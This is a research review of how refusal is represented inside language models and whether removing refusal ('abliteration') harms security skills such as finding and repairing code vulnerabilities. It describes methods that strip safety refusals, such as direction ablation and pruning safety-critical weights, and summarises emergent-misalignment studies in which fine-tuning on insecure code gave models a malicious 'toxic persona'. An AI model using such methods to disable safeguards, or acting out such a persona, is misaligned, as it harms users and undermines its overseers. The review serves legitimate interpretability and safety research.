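The second result is weaker than it looks, because "No" was both the correct answer and a refusal word. A reader of the researchers' post about the study pointed out that saying "No" differs from declining to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may act shallowly, by making refusal words more likely. If so, "No" would have become more likely whatever the model's judgement of harm. The first result does not have this problem. The harmfulness direction normally makes a model refuse, but here it produced an affirmative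 answer, which is hard to explain if the direction only encodes refusal.

Harmfulness directions also varied more between types of risk than refusal directions did, and training a model to accept harmful instructions barely changed its internal signal of harmfulness. A refusal-ablated model may therefore still be able to recognise attacks, a skill security analysts need. *HARC* (2026) describes a training method that couples the harmfulness and refusal directions to make models safer without loss of general capability.

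Factual knowledge also seems largely separate from refusal. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) gave two open models 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, 1,987 of them on cybersecurity, both with and without the answer options. The models often refused the open-ended versions but almost never the multiple-choice ones. They also chose the right option about as often on questions they usually refused in open-ended form as on questions they never refused. Removing the refusal direction left the probabilities of the answer letters essentially unchanged.

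This fits the gate hypothesis but can't confirm it. The formula for the loss implies that removing a component that is barely present would change little, even if knowledge and refusal overlapped. Epifantsev and colleagues measured how closely activations in Llama 3.1 8B pointed along the refusal direction, on a scale where 1 means exactly along it and 0 means at right angles. Clearly harmful prompts scored about 0.34, and the open-ended questions that the model usually refused scored 0.11 to 0.12. The multiple-choice versions scored below 0.04, close to the 0.03 of harmless prompts. Answering multiple-choice questions also demands much less than tracing a flaw through a program.

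### Turning refusal up

Researchers can also strengthen refusal and test whether other abilities suffer. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues did this with Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a set of many thousands. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable concept. The researchers found a feature linked to refusal and held it at a high value while the model ran.

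On one test set, refusals of unsafe prompts rose from 58% to 91% with moderate amplification and to 96% with strong amplification. Refusals of safe prompts rose from 6% to 41% and then 68%. Scores on general ability tests also fell steeply, from 68.8% to 58.6% and then 36.0% on MMLU, and from 82.5% to 70.0% and then 35.6% on GSM8K, a mathematics test. The researchers found no refusals among the model's answers to these tests, so the scores fell because it got more questions wrong. On MMLU, it chose option C far too often.

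O'Brien and colleagues conclude that these losses reflect the limits of feature steering in general, though they first present them as a sign that refusal features may be deeply entangled with general ability. As a control, they also amplified an unrelated feature that makes the model talk about Western philosophy. The model then credited the computer scientist Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles, and on some tests its scores fell even further than with the refusal feature.

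### Losses in reasoning models

The strongest evidence that ablation harms general ability comes from reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026) studied four open reasoning models. Two were small DeepSeek models that had learned to reason by imitating the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The third, Qwen3-8B, had learned similarly from a larger Qwen model. The fourth was GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning and explicitly taught to reason about safety policies.

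The researchers collected 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts. For each prompt they generated five chains of thought, and for each chain five answers, which another model scored from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance. Scores were much more similar among answers that followed the same chain of thought than among all answers to the same prompt. The models therefore made at least some of their refusal decisions while reasoning. In the DeepSeek model based on Llama, the first sentence of the chain often determined whether the model refused. For one prompt, two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average scores of 0.98 and 0.00.

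A decision spread over a long text is harder to capture in a single direction. Yamaguchi and colleagues computed one direction from activations at the end of the prompt and another by averaging over the whole chain of thought, and the two were generally dissimilar. Ablating the chain-of-thought direction still cut GPT-OSS-20B's refusal rate from 93.4% to 3.5% on 487 held-out prompts. The effect was less dependable on 24 prompts that all four models normally refused every time, where average compliance reached 0.89 in one DeepSeek model but only about 0.5 in Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B.

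They then compared the stock and ablated versions on three tests that have nothing to do with refusal:

- AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for strong school students
- GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions
- BBEH Mini, a collection of hard reasoning problems

The ablated model scored lower in ten of the twelve comparisons, typically by 5–30% of the original model's score. A model that started at 60%, for example, would fall to between 42% and 57%. The overall pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. If each comparison were a coin toss, ten or more losses out of twelve would occur only about 2% of the time. That figure is rough because the three results for each model depend on the same edit. Single results are less certain, especially on AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems.

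### Entanglement or a blunt edit?

Yamaguchi and colleagues say the losses suggest "partial entanglement" between the refusal direction and general capability. The losses are probably real, but an imprecise edit could also have caused them.

The direction may contain more than refusal. The researchers ran the benchmark tests with the version averaged over chains of thought. In their printed examples from GPT-OSS-20B, the reasoning before a refusal is a few lines about policy, while the reasoning before compliance is longer and works on the task. The difference between the two averages could therefore include a signal for working through a problem, and removing that signal would hurt mathematics even if refusal and mathematics shared nothing. Testing the end-of-prompt direction on the same benchmarks would help check this, although editing GPT-OSS-20B with that direction left about 40% of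 its responses to harmful prompts unfinished, some of them stuck in loops or full of gibberish.

Long answers also magnify small errors. Suppose a solution takes 50 steps and the model gets each one right 99% of the time. It solves 0.99^50, or about 61%, of the problems. If an edit lowers the rate per step to 98.5%, the model solves about 47%, a relative loss of 22%. Half a percentage point per step would hardly show on a multiple-choice test that the model answers at once. This may be why Arditi and colleagues found such small losses in 2024 and Yamaguchi and colleagues found larger ones. The two studies also used different models, tests and ways of computing the direction, so we can't conclude that reasoning models explain the difference.

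A random-direction control would rule out part of the blunt-edit explanation. The researcher picks a random direction, scales it to length 1, removes it the same way as the refusal direction, and repeats the tests. If scores fall as much as before, the damage comes from editing the model at all. If they hold steady, something about the refusal direction matters. Yamaguchi and colleagues' benchmark comparison lacks this control, since it includes only the stock and ablated versions of each model.

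Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, tested whether models can recognise that an attacker had forced the opening words of their previous answer. Removing the refusal direction from six models of 8 to 32 billion weights almost eliminated this ability. Removing a random direction as a control also reduced it in most cases, so the first result alone does not show that the ability depends on refusal.

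When removing a random direction makes no difference, the result is harder to interpret, because the edit may simply have been too small to do harm. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies how models decline to answer questions that are ambiguous, beyond their knowledge or unsafe, reports a typical overlap of only about 0.02 between its random directions and the one under study. Intervening along the random directions had no clear effect on how often the model abstained. With 4,096 dimensions, a random direction would typically carry about 1.6% of an activation's length, compared with the 34% that Epifantsev and colleagues measured for the refusal direction on clearly harmful prompts. A random-direction control can therefore show that the choice of direction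 matters, but not that it matters because the direction represents refusal.

A better control is a direction that represents a different concept and is equally strong in the activations. O'Brien and colleagues' philosophy feature served roughly this purpose. If removing equally strong directions for formality or sentiment lowered AIME scores as much as removing refusal did, there would be no reason to think that refusal has a special connection with reasoning. A larger loss from removing refusal would be better evidence of overlap, particularly if it persisted with directions as precise as those of Wollschläger and colleagues. Results also depend on the editing method and the model's architecture. Across these, Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, found changes in GSM8K scores ranging from a gain of 1.5 points to a loss of 18.8.

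Political censorship shows what real entanglement might look like. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, removed a direction for politically sensitive content from four open models and asked them about topics such as the Tiananmen Square protests. Three gave accurate answers, as expected if censorship only blocked the answers. The fourth invented events in 72% of its answers. Frank also removed sentiment, formality and random directions as controls, and concluded that the effect was specific to the political direction. On Frank's reading, the fourth model's factual knowledge was tied to its censorship mechanism, so removing the mechanism damaged the knowledge. But a model that had never learned the facts would also invent them. Distinguishing these explanations would require showing that the unedited model had learned the facts, perhaps with multiple-choice questions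 like those of Epifantsev and colleagues.

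## Do insecure code and harmful intent share internal features?

Most experiments that weaken refusal inside a model test its mathematics or general knowledge afterward. Refusal might overlap more with security skill, because judging whether a request is malicious is similar to judging whether code is dangerous, and a model might use the same features for both.

### What would count as shared machinery

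The simplest sign of shared features would be overlap between the directions for insecure code and refusal. Researchers can average activations to find a direction that separates vulnerable code from fixed code, as they do for refusal, and then measure the overlap between the two directions as cosine similarity. Random directions typically overlap by only about 0.016, so 0.3 would be substantial. It would still be weak evidence, because the two directions might share only a topic or a prompt format.

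Finding that refusal and the detection of flaws depend on the same components would be better evidence. Attention in each layer consists of parallel units called heads, and researchers could test whether switching off the same few heads impairs both behaviours.

The most direct test is to change one behaviour and measure the other. Paired comparisons remove refusal and measure security skill. Researchers could also strengthen the model's signal for vulnerable code and count how often it then refuses harmless requests.

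### Reading vulnerabilities from activations

A probe predicts something about the input, such as whether code is vulnerable, from a model's activations. Most probes are linear, which means they take the dot product of the activation with a single direction. If such a simple classifier works, the activations contain the information in an accessible form, whether or not the model uses it.

*When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say* (Melo, Catarino and colleagues, 2026) studied eight open models with 6.7 to 15 billion weights, using pairs of C code samples, one with a vulnerability and one with the fix. On held-out pairs, the vulnerable version lay further along the average "vulnerable minus fixed" direction in the model's activations up to 88% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

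Probes that classified a single piece of code did much worse. Their best AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random vulnerable sample above a random fixed one, was about 0.65, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. A probe can order pairs correctly and still do poorly on single samples. Suppose one function scores 10 before its fix and 9 after, and another scores 3 before and 2 after. Both pairs are in the right order, but no single threshold separates vulnerable code from fixed code, because the first function's fixed version (9) scores higher than the second's vulnerable version (3).

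The same models distinguished types of flaw, such as buffer overflows and path traversal, much more clearly (median AUROC 0.88). They seem to represent what code does better than whether it is safe. But all eight models are fairly small, and *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* (2025) reports that probes for vulnerable code become more accurate as models get larger.

Activations can also contain information that a model's answers do not show. Wiryadi (2026), in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, trained probes on four types of flaw in Python code. On new code with the same types of flaw, the probes were 72–77% accurate, while the models themselves were right about half the time when asked for a yes-or-no answer. On 147 real vulnerabilities of other types, the probes scored the vulnerable function above its fixed version in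 61–67% of cases. The models' written verdicts were the same for both functions in 72–97% of cases.

The probe's advantage over good prompting was smaller. When Wiryadi let the models reason first and read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" instead of their written answers, the models ranked 45–58% of pairs correctly, and the probe was significantly better for only one of the five. Still, a model that answers "yes" to both functions in a pair has not refused, so refusal does not explain all of the gap between what models represent and what they output.

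### Vulnerability or surface style?

A probe can succeed by detecting something that merely accompanies vulnerabilities, such as code length. In Melo and colleagues' main dataset, the vulnerable code was 20% longer on average. After the researchers removed the effect of length from the activations, each model's best AUROC was still between 0.64 and 0.66.

The pairs themselves are a harder problem, because each consists of code before and after an edit, and patches tend to leave similar traces, such as an extra check. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the direction could therefore represent edited code rather than secure code. Ruling this out would require pairs from harmless edits, such as tidying up a function without changing what it does. Such data are scarce for C, and a comparable C++ dataset they cite has only 16 examples.

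Tests on unfamiliar types of flaw are also inconclusive. A direction that Melo and colleagues derived from buffer overflows correctly ordered 84% of information-disclosure pairs. This could be because models have a general concept of vulnerable code, or because patches of all kinds look alike. Wiryadi's lower figures are perhaps more realistic, since that study never split a software project between the training and test sets. In preliminary runs, though, its probes did no better than chance on types of flaw that occur mainly in C and C++. Models probably represent something about vulnerability, but current probes cannot cleanly separate it from signs that code has been patched.

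### Heads that carry information and heads that use it

Yan and Yao (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, asked which parts of a model determine whether it writes secure code. They had Llama 3.1 8B write Python programs. They labelled the results with CodeQL, a tool that scans code for known vulnerability patterns, and assembled 9,342 pairs of secure and vulnerable solutions. Probes on the best layers were 71–87% accurate.

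For each of five types of flaw, the researchers then switched off the 256 heads with the most accurate probes, one at a time, and measured how much the model's preference for the secure solution changed. A head's probe accuracy had almost no relation to its influence, with correlations between −0.07 and 0.02. The most influential head for each type of flaw ranked 64th or lower in probe accuracy. Probes might therefore detect information about both refusal and vulnerability in a head that affects neither behaviour.

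Yan and Yao also steered the model while it wrote. They added a direction for secure code at the heads that most influenced security, and a direction for working code at the heads that most influenced correctness. The table shows the results on a separate set of coding questions.

| Type of flaw | Vulnerable programs, before → after | Correct programs, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 32.9% → 30.0% | 72.9% → 61.4% |
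| Cross-site scripting | 54.9% → 3.9% | 90.2% → 82.3% |
| Code injection | 51.0% → 37.2% | 25.5% → 27.5% |
| Improper certificate validation | 5.9% → 7.8% | 41.2% → 60.8% |
| Unsafe deserialization | 64.7% → 0% | 58.8% → 94.1% |

These are best-case figures, because the researchers chose the steering strength using the same questions on which they tested it. The effect also varied greatly between types of vulnerability. It was largest for unsafe deserialization, where most fixes replace a dangerous function with a safer one, so that direction may represent little more than a preference for certain libraries. *Many Repairs, One Direction* (2026), which steers models towards safer use of cryptographic functions, notes that it is unclear how well such steering transfers between types of vulnerability.

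A near-zero cosine between the directions for code security and refusal would not show that they are independent. Yan and Yao found that the directions for security and correctness were nearly at right angles, with average cosines between −0.16 and 0.08, and that the most influential heads were mostly different. Yet steering only towards secure code reduced the share of correct programs from 72.9% to 54.3% on path traversal and from 25.5% to 9.8% on code injection. Wollschläger and colleagues also found that refusal directions with near-zero cosines were not necessarily independent.

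### Emergent misalignment

The best-known evidence connecting insecure code with harmful intent comes from a fine-tuning experiment. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 ordinary requests for Python code, paired with answers containing vulnerabilities that the assistant did not mention. The resulting model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

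The experiment included a control group of examples in which the user asked for insecure code and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching or testing a security scanner. According to Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, the assistant's answers were identical in the control and experimental datasets. Training on the control data did not cause broad misalignment, and neither did training on secure code.

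Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They asked each model 44 questions, including what it would do as ruler of the world, and counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people or promoted illegal or unethical acts. They also trained models on bad advice about health, law, personal finance or car maintenance. These models became more misaligned than those trained on insecure code, so the effect does not depend on anything particular to software vulnerabilities.

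The connection between insecure code and malice evidently doesn't depend on refusal training either. The researchers repeated the experiment with a helpful-only version of GPT-4o, which had no refusal training. This version scored 7% for misalignment before the experiment, but its misaligned answers were limited to a few narrow areas. After fine-tuning on the bad data, it became about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary model. When the researchers used reinforcement learning on OpenAI's o3-mini, the helpful-only version became substantially more misaligned than the ordinary one, although it still refused some requests. Refusal training may even have weakened the connection in o3-mini.

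### Persona features

To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They selected the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after training on bad data, then strengthened and weakened them to see which controlled misalignment. Ten had especially strong effects. The strongest was active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the others related to sarcasm.

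Strengthening the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned to imitate many characters from its original training text. A villain is more likely than a helpful assistant to hand over sabotaged code without comment, so the model can easily fit the new data by strengthening its villain persona. It then also starts doing other things a villain would do. After reinforcement learning that rewarded insecure code, the helpful-only o3-mini referred to a "bad boy" persona in its reasoning.

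The feature's activity also rose when only 5% of the training examples contained insecure code, well before the model gave any misaligned answers in the tests.

In a 2026 follow-up, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found a similar pattern outside OpenAI, in four open-weight models. Fine-tuning on misaligned data strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features for safety and for the model's identity as an assistant. Strengthening single features in well-behaved models produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The researchers also searched a million web documents for the likely origin of these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

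### Intent or knowledge?

The control group suggests that training on insecure code causes misalignment through the intent the model infers. Both groups of models trained on the same vulnerabilities, and only the user's stated purpose differed. If knowledge of vulnerabilities caused the misalignment, it should have affected both groups. The results with bad car advice support the same conclusion, because they involve no security knowledge.

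The control group may, however, have learned less. A request for insecure code already explains why the answer is insecure, so the model needs a smaller change to fit the data. It can also learn to write insecure code only when asked, and there is no reason to expect that rule to affect other topics. A better control would match the two groups on how much their weights changed.

Giordani offers some evidence against the idea that only the amount of learning differed. Using an open Qwen model, Giordani calculated each example's gradient, the direction in which training would push the weights. Gradients from the same dataset were often similar, while those from different datasets were often at right angles or opposed. But Giordani subtracted the mean from the gradients before comparing them, which would itself create opposition if that mean covered both datasets. For example, subtracting an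 overall average of 11 from two groups with averages of 10 and 12 leaves −1 and +1. The result shows that stated purpose affects what the model learns, but not that the two kinds of training push the weights in opposite directions.

Giordani proposes that fine-tuning on insecure code undoes earlier alignment training, so the model reverts to how it behaved before. Giordani reports that alignment training changes the model's response to insecure code along a direction very similar to one along which it changes the response to toxic text. This is the closest thing to a shared feature of insecure code and harmful content, but any two kinds of text might show the same similarity, since alignment training also changes a model's general style. A comparison with secure code or cooking advice would help rule that out. Giordani's explanation also does not easily account for Wang and colleagues' helpful-only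 GPT-4o, which became misaligned without having had any refusal training to lose. That model had still learned to act as an assistant, though, and fine-tuning could have undone that instead.

A model can infer bad intent from sabotaged code only if it recognises the sabotage, so inferred intent and security knowledge cannot be completely separate. Information about the vulnerability probably feeds into the judgement of intent. Spotting the vulnerability does not depend on inferring intent, though, so a model with a weaker villain feature could still do it.

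Wang and colleagues took the model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it again on a small amount of good data. About 120 examples of secure code removed the misalignment. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%, but the resulting model was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. The habit of writing vulnerabilities and the malicious persona are therefore at least partly separable. None of these experiments tested whether changing the persona features affects a model's ability to find or repair vulnerabilities.

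### Does safety have its own weights?

Another approach is to look for refusal in the weights instead of the activations. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) estimated how much each weight in two Llama 2 chat models mattered for refusing harmful requests and for following ordinary instructions. About 3% of the weights mattered for refusing harmful requests but not for following ordinary instructions. Removing them raised the share of harmful requests the models failed to refuse from zero to over 90%, but barely lowered average scores on six tests of language understanding and common sense.

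This looks like good evidence that refusal is a separate mechanism, but none of the six tests involved code or security. Wei and colleagues also removed examples with sensitive phrases from the set of ordinary instructions, which may have taken out much of whatever security content it had. A weight used for both refusal and security analysis could then have looked like one used only for refusal.

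Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, reached a nearly opposite conclusion with five small Llama and Qwen models. They identified the main directions in which safety training had changed the weights. They then fine-tuned the models on either mathematics or harmful answers and kept only the part of each new weight change that lay along those directions. For both mathematics and harmfulness, this preserved more of the new behaviour than keeping an equally large part along random directions. When they fine-tuned on both kinds of data together and removed the part along the safety directions, mathematical skill and harmfulness both fell.

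They also measured how much the main directions of different weight changes overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 1. The changes from safety training overlapped more with those from mathematics training than with those from harmful training. If safety had its own region, safety training and harmful training should have overlapped most, since one undoes the other. The activations also showed no sign of a separate region, because those for two sets of harmful prompts were not consistently more similar to each other than to those for mathematics problems.

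The two studies can both be right. Safety training may mostly change parts of the model that many skills use, while refusal also depends on a small number of weights that ordinary tasks hardly need. Ponkshe and colleagues looked at the largest patterns of change, so they could easily have missed a single direction that strongly affects refusal. Neither study included a security task, so neither shows whether security skill depends mainly on the shared parts or on the few weights that refusal needs.

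### The missing comparison with refusal

No published study appears to have directly measured the overlap between refusal features and the features that detect vulnerabilities. Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*. They showed models a secure and an insecure version of the same program, labelled A and B, and compared activations when the chosen letter stood for the secure version with activations when it stood for the insecure one. The resulting directions were similar across Python, C++ and Java, with cosine similarities from 0.58 to 0.95.

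Wendlinger and colleagues then asked whether these directions differ from those for other concepts, including refusal. They plotted the directions from every layer of Llama 3.1 8B in two dimensions, and the code-security directions formed a group far from the rest. Such plots discard most of the information about angles, so directions that look far apart can still overlap. Hallucination, for example, also appears far from code security in the plots, but the researchers report a cosine of −0.13 between the two in the same model, about eight times the typical size for random directions. They report no cosine for refusal, and they did not test whether changing refusal affects code security.

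Researchers already have the methods for a proper test. They could train one vulnerability probe on a stock model and another on its refusal-ablated version, using the same pairs of vulnerable and fixed code. If removing the refusal direction made the pairs harder to tell apart, and removing an equally strong unrelated direction did not, then refusal and vulnerability detection would share internal features. Neither model would have to write an answer, so refusals and hedging could not distort the result. For now, the most direct evidence comes from paired comparisons on security tasks.

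## Vulnerability analysis with refusal intact and removed

Two studies from the summer of 2026 ran paired comparisons on security tasks. Li and colleagues tested defensive work, from finding a flaw to fixing it. In *Willing but Unable*, Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026) asked models to add a flaw to safe code.

Li and colleagues tested two stock models, Google's Gemma 4 31B and Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B, along with refusal-ablated versions that other people had published. Every model generated the most likely next token at each step, so random sampling did not affect the results. They tested Gemma on every task, but Qwen only on detection, CWE labelling and line location.

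Each task came in three wordings. The neutral wording used ordinary code-review language. The authorised wording added that this was an internal security review with permission to inspect the code. The third used professional security terms, asking for example about attacker-controlled input or exploitability. All three made the same legitimate request. Under the gate hypothesis, removing refusal should help mainly with the two wordings that use security language.

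### Detection and CWE labels

Removing refusal changed little in the two simplest tasks. The table shows averages over the three wordings, with the stock model listed first. The last column is the overall score divided by the share of usable answers, which measures answer quality.

| Task and model | Usable answers | Overall score | Score among usable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, Gemma | 97.5% → 97.4% | 58.4% → 57.2% | 59.9% → 58.7% |
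| Detection, Qwen | 96.6% → 91.7% | 55.7% → 56.8% | 57.7% → 62.0% |
| CWE label, Gemma | 97.3% → 97.3% | 19.3% → 18.5% | 19.8% → 19.0% |
| CWE label, Qwen | 97.7% → 92.7% | 13.5% → 15.8% | 13.8% → 17.1% |

With refusal removed, Gemma lost about a point on each task and Qwen gained one or two. Each version of Gemma gave 3,600 answers on detection, and chance alone could easily produce a difference of 1.2 points in a sample that size. The stock models almost always answered, so they had few refusals to remove.

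The edited Qwen gave fewer usable answers than the stock version, although it was expected to refuse less. Li and colleagues count both refusals and malformed answers as unusable, so the edit probably made the model worse at following the required format.

This also complicates the apparent gain in quality. Among usable answers, Qwen's detection score rose from 57.7% to 62.0%, but the edited model may have given fewer usable answers on the harder samples. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark for language models that grade text, warns that when a change affects whether a model answers, comparing only the answered items means the change also affects which items are compared. The benchmark therefore also reports worst-case bounds. If all unusable answers are counted as wrong, and then all as right, the stock Qwen's accuracy lies between 55.7% and 59.1%, and the edited version's between 56.8% and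 65.2%. The ranges overlap, so these figures don't establish that Qwen became better at detection.

### How wording changed the comparison

The effect of removing refusal depended on the prompt's wording, which the averages don't show. With neutral wording, the stock Gemma gave the right CWE label for 23.0% of samples and the edited one for 18.0%. With the authorised wording, the stock model fell to 17.3% and the edited one rose slightly to 18.8%. Qwen's detection scores followed the same pattern. The stock version led by about three points with neutral wording but trailed by nearly five, 52.8% to 57.7%, when the prompt used security terms.

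Li and colleagues suggest that safety mechanisms may react to words associated with misuse even when the task is legitimate. Open refusals can't explain the Gemma result, since about 97% of Gemma's answers were usable. For their explanation to hold, the wording must have made Gemma's answers less accurate.

However, wording can do that without refusal. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, gave eight language models the same code with different surrounding text. One prompt might ask the model to verify that code met security standards, and another to identify threats in it. Changing the text made models more or less likely to call code vulnerable, but no better at telling vulnerable code from safe code. Correct detections and false alarms rose and fell together by similar amounts. Models often switched their verdict from safe to vulnerable without finding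 the actual flaw.

A follow-up experiment by Li and colleagues helps separate the two explanations. They kept the code and task fixed and varied the amount of security vocabulary over four levels, with and without a statement of authorisation. They tested the Gemma pair on 397 samples for CWE labelling and 300 for line location. The stock model again led on CWE labelling under neutral vocabulary. Without the statement of authorisation, the difference in scores shifted in the edited model's favour by an average of 0.8 points for each added level of security vocabulary.

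They also counted how often each model's CWE label differed from the one it gave under neutral vocabulary. In the experiment without the authorisation statement, the stock model's rate rose from 28% to 33% as the security terms became denser, while the edited model's rate stayed near 29%. Most of the sensitivity to wording therefore remained after refusal was removed, and refusal could account for perhaps four of the 33 percentage points. Even that is uncertain, because the experiment had no control that changed as many words in the prompt using only words unrelated to security.

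### Finding the vulnerable line

Li and colleagues got their most consistent result on line location, where the model had to list the lines that contained the flaw. A Top-1 hit means that the first line it listed was one of the labelled lines. Each wording covered 700 samples. The stock model again ranks first in the table.

| Wording | Gemma, Top-1 | Qwen, Top-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 10.57% → 11.86% | 6.57% → 10.00% |
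| Authorised | 8.29% → 9.43% | 3.43% → 6.57% |
| Security terms | 8.14% → 9.00% | 2.29% → 4.29% |
| All three | 9.00% → 10.10% | 4.10% → 6.95% |

Over all 2,100 prompts, the edited Qwen had 146 hits and the stock version 86. For Gemma the figures were 212 and 189, a much less convincing gap. A second measure, line F1, combines precision (the share of listed lines that are labelled) with recall (the share of labelled lines that the model listed):

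F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Qwen's average F1 rose from 2.08% to 3.91%, and Gemma's only from 3.84% to 4.00%.

Weakening refusal raised Qwen's hit rate by 3.4 percentage points with neutral wording but only 2.0 with security terms, whereas a simple block on answers should have produced the larger gain with security terms. The relative gain was larger with security terms, where the edited model had about 1.9 times as many hits as the original, compared with 1.5 times under neutral wording. But security terms also cut the edited model's hit rate by more than half, from 10.00% to 4.29%, so most of their effect on Qwen remained when refusal was weakened.

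Li and colleagues then asked both Gemma models to identify the lines that caused a flaw, such as the place where a check was missing. The 180 prompts came from Vul4J, a collection of real Java vulnerabilities. The first line the stock model named was correct 53 times, compared with 51 for the edited model. The edited model had the higher F1, 10.1% against 9.3%. These differences are too small to show that either model is better.

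All of these scores are low. A model that finds the right line in one sample out of ten has little skill for refusal training to damage, and a small change in its behavior can shift its score by a large proportion. Stronger models may behave differently. Shahriar and colleagues mention that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 previously unknown flaws in Firefox, work that these tests barely resemble.

### Java repair

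The stock and edited Gemma models differed most on repair. Li and colleagues asked both to fix 59 Java vulnerabilities in each of the three wordings, for 177 tasks in all. The stock model's patch compiled in 9.0% of tasks and the edited model's in 32.8%. The size of the gap depended on whether the wording was neutral.

| Stage reached | Neutral wording, 59 tasks | Two security wordings, 118 tasks |
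|---|---|---|
| Usable patch | 32 → 40 | 21 → 80 |
| Patch applied to the source code | 29 → 38 | 15 → 77 |
| Project compiled | 11 → 19 | 5 → 39 |
| Trigger no longer worked | 3 → 2 | 0 → 10 |
| All tests passed | 2 → 1 | 0 → 5 |

On the same bugs, the stock model produced 32 usable patches with neutral wording, 13 when the prompt mentioned authorisation and 8 when it used security terms. Wording made little difference to the edited model at the early stages. Its combined counts there for the two security wordings were almost exactly double its neutral counts, as expected with twice as many tasks.

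Stating authorisation evidently didn't make Gemma less likely to refuse. Campbell and colleagues also found that it didn't reduce refusals, but the students in their data who mentioned authorisation may have been making more sensitive requests. Here the tasks were identical, so the added wording itself must have lowered the number of usable patches.

The gap in compiled patches also partly reflects answer quality. The edited model gave 2.3 times as many usable patches as the stock model, and 48% of them compiled, compared with 30% of the stock model's. Its compile rate was thus 1.6 times as high, so it produced 3.6 times as many compiled patches. More of this difference came from the number of usable patches than from their quality. The difference in quality is also harder to interpret, because the two models gave usable patches for different sets of tasks.

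Many of the missing patches were probably not refusals. Even with refusal removed and the wording neutral, the model produced no usable patch for 19 of the 59 bugs. Li and colleagues don't separate open refusals from replies that discussed the bug without giving a patch or that broke the required format. But general trouble with the format cannot explain the fall from 32 to 8, because the required format stayed the same.

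The last two rows support much weaker conclusions. The difference between six complete repairs and two, out of 177 tasks each, could easily be due to chance. The 177 tasks consist of 59 bugs that each appear three times, so the six repairs may involve fewer than six different bugs.

### Neutral repair in other languages

Li and colleagues also tested repair in Python and in C and C++, using only the neutral wording. In C and C++, the stock model did better at every stage they report. It produced 62 usable patches for 65 bugs, of which 36 compiled and 7 passed the final test. The edited model produced 54 usable patches, of which 29 compiled and 4 passed. In Python, the final counts out of 71 were 6 for the stock model and 5 for the edited model.

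A score of 7 to 4 is weak evidence by itself, but the difference in usable answers is stronger. Across the two tests, the stock model failed to give a usable patch for 6 of 136 bugs and the edited model for 21, a gap that chance would rarely produce. Removing refusal should only make a model answer more often, so the extra failures are probably side effects of the edit, like the edited Qwen's unusable answers in detection.

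### Which hypothesis fits?

The repair results fit the gate hypothesis best. Security wording sharply reduced the number of patches the stock model gave, and removing refusal eliminated that effect. With neutral wording, the stock model completed 15 repairs across Java, Python, C and C++, and the edited model completed 10. That difference could be due to chance, but it gives no reason to think an intact refusal direction makes Gemma worse at repair. Refusal training could still have caused lasting damage, since a paired comparison can't distinguish that from a gate.

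Qwen's gain in line location under neutral wording is the one result the gate hypothesis doesn't explain. The edited model had 70 hits in 700 and the stock model had 46. If the models were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur about 2% of the time, according to a test that treats the two sets of results as independent. Qwen produced a usable answer to about 99% of line-location prompts in the overview test, so refusals can't account for the gap. Gemma's gain under neutral wording, from 74 hits to 83, could easily be due to chance.

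Entanglement could explain the gain, if the features behind refusal also interfere with locating vulnerable lines. But Li and colleagues would have seen the same gain if the edit had only made Qwen more likely to name a line. A model scores zero when it reports no vulnerable line in code that contains one, so guessing more often can raise its score. F1 penalises extra lines within a sample, but it doesn't measure how often a model would flag safe code. Running both versions on the repaired functions would distinguish the two explanations. If the edited Qwen named lines there just as readily, the gain would have come from more guessing rather than greater skill.

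### Side effects of the edit

Edits that remove refusal do change how readily models commit to an answer. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) compared stock and refusal-ablated versions of a Gemma and a Qwen model on predicting whether shares on the Warsaw stock exchange would rise or fall in the coming week. The stock versions made all 10,800 of their predictions without refusing, so ablation had no refusals to remove on this task.

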